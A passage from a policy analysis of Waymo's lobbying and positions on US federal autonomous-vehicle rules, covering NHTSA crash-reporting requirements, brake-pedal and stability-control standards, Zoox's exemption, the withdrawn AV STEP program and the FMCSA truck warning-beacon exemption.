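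The Self-Driving Coalition, as AVIA was then called, asked NHTSA in 2021 to drop the monthly reports on minor crashes or at least set a damage threshold. Critics of the order pointed out that even a slight paint scratch could count as property damage, and suggested a cutoff of $250 or $1,000. The coalition also wanted one company to be able to file for everyone involved in a crash, and an end to the forms confirming that nothing had happened. It suggested that NHTSA either rule once that certain kinds of information were confidential or accept confidentiality requests in weekly or monthly batches.

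Under Biden, NHTSA rejected the proposals for a threshold, a single filer and an end to empty forms. It argued that a threshold would make companies estimate repair costs, and that a large carmaker with its own workshop might not have to report a crash that a small developer using an outside garage would. It also declined to rule generally on confidentiality. But it accepted the coalition's request to label the injury entry as "alleged", and the Los Angeles report lists the minor injury that way.

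Under Trump, NHTSA granted the requests for a damage threshold, a single filer and an end to empty forms. Its earlier objection to a threshold is still reasonable, because the company whose car crashed estimates the damage. The current order also lets a company make one confidentiality request for all the reports it submits at the same time.

The industry objected to mandatory reporting largely because of its cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* argued that compliance would burden startups most and that one-day deadlines would produce inaccurate reports. The Self-Driving Coalition estimated that a monthly crash report took between 2 and 24 hours. NHTSA now assumes two hours for any report and estimates the total labor cost for all companies at about $2.4 million a year, slightly more than Waymo alone spent on federal lobbying in 2025.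 Even if the agency's estimate is several times too low, the cost is a weak reason for Waymo to want fewer reports, though it could matter to a startup with few staff.

In late 2021, NHTSA forecast about 350 reportable ADS crashes a year. By 2026 its forecast had risen to 5,425, even with the new threshold. Growth in the number of driverless cars probably explains most of the increase.

### Why Waymo benefits from the reports

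Waymo has a good reason to want mandatory reporting to continue. In its published safety comparisons, Waymo divides the number of crashes it has reported under the order by the miles its cars have driven, then compares the result with an estimate for human drivers. Because Waymo must file these reports and faces penalties for false ones, outsiders have more reason to trust the crash counts than if Waymo chose which crashes to disclose.

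Waymo supplies the mileage because the order does not collect it. Without mileage, crash counts can badly mislead. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has ten times as many crashes as one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but only one-fifth the crash rate. Waymo has the largest driverless fleet, so raw counts are likely to make it look worse than its smaller rivals.

Differences in data collection distort the counts further. Waymo's cars have sensors and cameras that record a crash in detail, while a carmaker may learn of a crash involving driver assistance only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Consumer Reports (2026) cited a federal investigation of Ford's driver assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another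 in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators called. Consumer Reports wants a rule requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes. Waymo would probably lose nothing from such a rule, since it already monitors its fleet.

The national repository Peña requested would address the mileage problem by collecting miles as well as crashes from every company. Waymo already cites its mileage publicly, so the requirement would add little burden for it, and the data would expose any competitor with a worse crash rate. Kevin Mullin, the California Democrat who later proposed the emergency-response bill, introduced a bill on autonomous vehicle data in 2025.

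In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It described the order as an early warning of defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of companies. The agency can request mileage if it needs it for an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal a fault however far the fleet has driven. But without mileage in the order, the public has no official way to check Waymo's claim that it is safer than human drivers, or to compare its safety with Tesla's or Zoox's.

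### What consumer advocates and state officials want

Consumer Reports supported the renewal but objected to redacted narratives. It accepted that trade secrets may need protection, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". Waymo's Los Angeles report supports that argument, because Waymo described the crash fully while withholding one passage. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it to release confidential information, and that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

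State motor vehicle officials focused on the damage threshold. In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), they argued that an ADS that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if the other driver caused the collision. Many small crashes can also reveal a pattern before a serious one happens. This is the best argument against the 2025 changes, but the Los Angeles crash is a poor example of it because the car was stuck in a line of traffic and had little room to get out of the way.

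The officials overstated how much the order now exempts. They read it as requiring a monthly report only if the damage exceeds $1,000 and the ADS vehicle was either the only vehicle involved or the one that hit the other, but either condition is enough. Waymo must still report a car that scrapes a pole, however cheap the repair. NHTSA defended the remaining exemption by saying that, in its experience with thousands of reports, minor "fender bender" crashes were less likely to give it anything to act on.

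The officials also asked for an entry recording whether the car was within its operational design domain. The form already has one, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential, and the agency says it cannot share confidential entries even with state governments.

That limit would matter more under the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set up a national repository and stop states from requiring reports of the crashes it covers. This would spare Waymo some duplicate reporting. California, for example, has since 2014 required companies testing Level 4 cars to report crashes with any amount of damage. But if the repository kept the order's confidentiality rules, state regulators would lose their own reports of those crashes and get the same redacted versions as the public. States could apparently still require reports of crashes too minor for the repository, so a high federal threshold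 would leave Waymo filing separately in any state that did.

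## What has Waymo asked for on vehicle safety standards and exemptions?

Waymo has pressed for new vehicle safety standards since at least 2019, although its cars comply with the existing ones. In late 2015, when Waymo was still part of Google, Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied in February 2016 that it could treat the driving system as the "driver" under some standards, but that others would need a rule change or an exemption, according to NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019).

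### How a pedal and a steering test get in the way

FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard for cars and light trucks, requires the main brakes to work "by means of a foot control". A car with no pedal violates this rule even if it stops in half the maximum distance allowed.

FMVSS No. 126 covers electronic stability control, which helps keep a car from skidding or rolling over. The standard does not require a steering wheel, but NHTSA tests the system with a machine mounted on the steering wheel that turns it in a programmed pattern. Without a steering wheel, the agency cannot run its test, and the manufacturer cannot know how the agency would judge the car. One suggested fix was to measure the angle of the front wheels instead.

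The brake rule is the more serious obstacle because it prohibits cars without a brake pedal. The steering test only creates uncertainty, since a manufacturer can certify a car without running NHTSA's own test. This probably explains why Zoox, whose robotaxi has neither a steering wheel nor pedals, asked for an exemption from the brake standard but not from the stability standard. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said in July 2026 that federal standards do not require a steering wheel but contain "indirect references" to one, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

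### Rewriting a standard or granting an exemption

NHTSA can remove such an obstacle by rewriting the standard. It has to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule, which can take years, but afterwards any manufacturer can build as many cars as it likes. A Part 555 exemption is usually quicker, but it helps only the company that applied, and it expires.

The applicant must meet one of four tests, which NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out:

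- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or try out a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- It would make it easier to develop or try out a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- Compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

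NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with the vehicle safety statute. Driverless car companies generally rely on the last three tests. An exemption on those grounds covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though the company can apply to renew it.

Zoox applied under the fourth test in August 2025, seeking relief from parts of eight standards, according to NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). It received a two-year exemption starting July 31, 2026, which allows 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in total. The limit applies to each year's vehicles, so the total can grow, although the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), had described it as 2,500 vehicles on the road at a given time. Zoox's demonstration fleet had only 105 vehicles when it won the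 exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

If Waymo's cars needed exemptions, its fleet of more than 4,000 would exceed one year's limit of 2,500. One forecast had Waymo importing 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, and those would also use up two years' allowance if they needed exemptions. The SELF DRIVE Act would raise the limit to 90,000 a year, more than twenty times the size of Waymo's fleet.

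An exemption is little evidence of how well a car drives itself. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA wrote that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system when deciding on an exemption. The agency compares vehicles, for example by checking whether a car without a pedal stops as quickly as one with a pedal. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that such cars are safe.

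NHTSA can still attach conditions to an exemption. An "operational authorization" governs how Zoox runs its cars, and the agency can restrict or expand it as the technology changes. Waymo needs no such authorization because its cars keep their manual controls. Zoox, the smaller company, therefore faces closer federal supervision of its operations, for reasons that have little to do with which company's cars drive better.

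### Waymo's 2019 letter

In May 2019, NHTSA asked for comments on how to test cars without manual controls. Waymo replied in an August letter that "NHTSA should move promptly to remove barriers while ensuring safety," according to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal.

Waymo also asked NHTSA to start with the standards that assume a human is driving and to leave unusual seating, such as rear-facing passenger seats, for later. It argued that new seating positions "are not vital to the development or deployment of AVs". This order was practical because a company can remove the pedals from an ordinary car without turning the seats around.

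In the letter, David Quinalty, then Waymo's head of federal policy, urged NHTSA not to wait for outside research to finish, according to *Self-driving carmakers urge regulators to whiff the steering wheel out the window*, a Verge article that the Center for Auto Safety reposted. The main research project, at Virginia Tech, was due to run until mid-2021. The center opposed making the rule changes a priority because it thought self-driving cars were "quite likely decades away" from being widely useful. Waymo has since proved the center wrong about the timing, but with cars that have steering wheels and without the rule changes it had requested.

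### From the 2020 notice to AV STEP

Waymo's later views are harder to document. In December 2020, weeks before the Biden administration took over from Trump's, NHTSA asked in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) how it might one day regulate the driving system itself, through mandatory disclosure, new standards or other means.

In 2022, NHTSA under Biden finalized a rule that adapted existing standards for protecting occupants in a crash to vehicles without manual controls. The agency had proposed it under Trump in March 2020. The rule did not address the brake pedal requirement, the kind of barrier Waymo had wanted the agency to tackle first. It is unclear whether Waymo commented on the rule.

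On January 15, 2025, five days before Trump succeeded Biden, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary program known as AV STEP. Participating companies would accept closer federal oversight, including reporting, public disclosure and a review by an independent assessor. In return, they could use two new kinds of exemption.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation welcomed the plan in December 2024 as a way around the 2,500 limit. It later warned that for most applicants the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the program's benefits. The National Safety Council objected to the plan and wanted the program to be mandatory. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, because it expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

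Waymo had little reason to join, since its fleet did not need the exemptions. The program might have given Waymo a federal endorsement to show skeptical cities, but NHTSA and the outside assessor would have helped decide whether it got one.

### The April 2025 framework and the new rules

On April 24, 2025, the second Trump administration's Transportation Department announced its own framework for driverless cars, promising to put safety first, remove unnecessary rules and help companies deploy the cars commercially. The same day, NHTSA eased crash reporting requirements and opened another exemption program, for research and demonstrations, to American-built vehicles. The program had previously covered only imported vehicles, which put companies that build in the United States at a disadvantage.

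NHTSA then began rewriting the standards themselves. The table compares the progress NHTSA listed in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (July 30, 2026) with the exemptions Zoox needed.

| FMVSS | Subject | Zoox exempt from part of it? | NHTSA's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | No | Planned |
| 102 | Gear shifting | No | Proposed |
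| 103, 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Yes | Proposed |
| 108 | Lights | Yes | Planned |
| 110 | Tire information placards | No | Proposed |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Yes | Planned |
| 126 | Stability control | No | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | Yes | Proposed |
| 201, 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | Yes | Planned |
| 205 | Window glass | Yes | Not listed |

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once this work is done. Zoox may still need one, because the list leaves out the glass standard.

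NHTSA published its brake proposal on June 26, 2026, ten years after it told Google that removing the pedal would require a rule change. The proposal would keep the pedal requirement for cars that people can drive. A car with no manual driving controls could omit the pedal but would have to stop within the same distance, measured from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command. The system that controls the brakes would have to be on board, so a company could not rely on braking signals from outside the car.

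Safety groups do not object to dropping outdated rules, but they want NHTSA to set safety benchmarks for driverless cars first. Shaun Kildare, research director at Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, worried about passengers who want to get out. "There needs to be a mechanism to say, 'I want off of this ride,'" he told Axios in *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026). His concern is fair, but a stop button that makes the car pull over would be safer than a brake pedal, which could cause a crash if a passenger stamped on it in fast traffic.

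AVIA, the trade group, supports the rewrite. Farrah told Axios that it would be "a dereliction of duty" for the government not to write rules for the modern era. Waymo's own position is less clear. We found no Waymo comment on the 2020 notice, AV STEP or the brake proposal, though the company may well have filed some in NHTSA's dockets. Its reaction to the April 2025 framework is also unclear.

Waymo's clearest recent statement came in February 2026, when Peña asked the Senate to end the requirement for manual controls. Waymo had asked the agency for much the same thing during the first Trump administration.

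### What Waymo would gain

New standards would be more useful to Waymo than exemptions. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* noted that Waymo was already giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities without an exemption. If Waymo ever wants a car with no driver's seat, it will want to make thousands of them and keep producing them for more than two years. None of Peña's four requests to the Senate was for a higher exemption limit.

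But new standards would also help Waymo's rivals, and sooner. Tesla designed its two-seat Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals and has not applied for an exemption. Axios reported that Tesla was counting on the Trump administration to remove the rules in its way. Zoox could expand past 5,000 vehicles if NHTSA addressed every standard on Zoox's list of exemptions. While the old rules stand, Waymo has the advantage of being able to grow without NHTSA's permission, which it could have tried to protect by defending those rules.

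There is no sign that Waymo tried to protect that lead by opposing other companies' petitions. None of the 120 comments on Zoox's application is known to be from Waymo. Opposing the petitions would also have been awkward, because Waymo had spent years calling the same standards a barrier.

### The truck beacons

The only exemption Waymo is known to have sought was for trucks, from a different agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). When a truck stops on the road or shoulder, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to place warning devices, usually reflective triangles, at set distances from it. A truck with nobody on board cannot do this. In 2023, under Biden, Waymo and Aurora, a driverless truck company, asked FMCSA to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead.

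The law required them to show that the beacons would be at least as safe as the triangles. Beacons can come on as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along a highway to place them. But a triangle set well behind a truck can warn drivers before they come around a bend or over a hill, and a light on the cab may not. The Teamsters, who want a human on board every driverless truck, opposed the application.

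In July 2024, the American Trucking Associations' *ATA Letter to FMCSA on Warning Triangle Exemption* (2024) noted that the application had been open for more than 16 months. By then, Waymo had shelved its trucking program. FMCSA denied the request in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, finding that the companies had not shown that the beacons would be as safe as warning triangles.

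Aurora challenged the denial in court, and in October 2025, under Trump, the agency gave it a temporary waiver to use beacons. Waymo no longer had any driverless trucks that could use them. The BUILD America 250 Act, the House's highway bill, also has a clause on beacons.

### Rules for how the cars drive

All of these changes concern the vehicle, but in July 2026 Morrison said NHTSA also planned to regulate how driverless cars behave on the road. The agency would first ask for comments on a list of "behavioral competencies", then write tests for those competencies so that a manufacturer could know "with certainty" whether its car passes. He wanted to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

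That is a tight schedule. At the end of July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the new standards. The consortium is due to run until about mid-2029, so the agency would have to write its rule from partial results or miss Morrison's deadline.

The rules are partly a response to Waymo's mistakes. Besides passing school buses, its vehicles had driven through construction zones at speed, which led Waymo to recall thousands of cars and suspend freeway service. Morrison also told the industry to keep its cars out of the way of emergency crews. NHTSA is updating its safety guidance for developers for the first time since 2017.

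Waymo does not appear to have responded publicly to the planned tests. In the safety case that Peña proposed, the company sets its own criteria, but under Morrison's plan NHTSA would set them. A car that failed the tests could be recalled even if Waymo's overall crash record was good.

Waymo might still want such a standard, because an FMVSS displaces differing state rules on the same point. NHTSA has said it wants a single national standard to replace the patchwork of state rules. For example, a federal test of how a car behaves around school buses could displace a state's own test without a new act of Congress.
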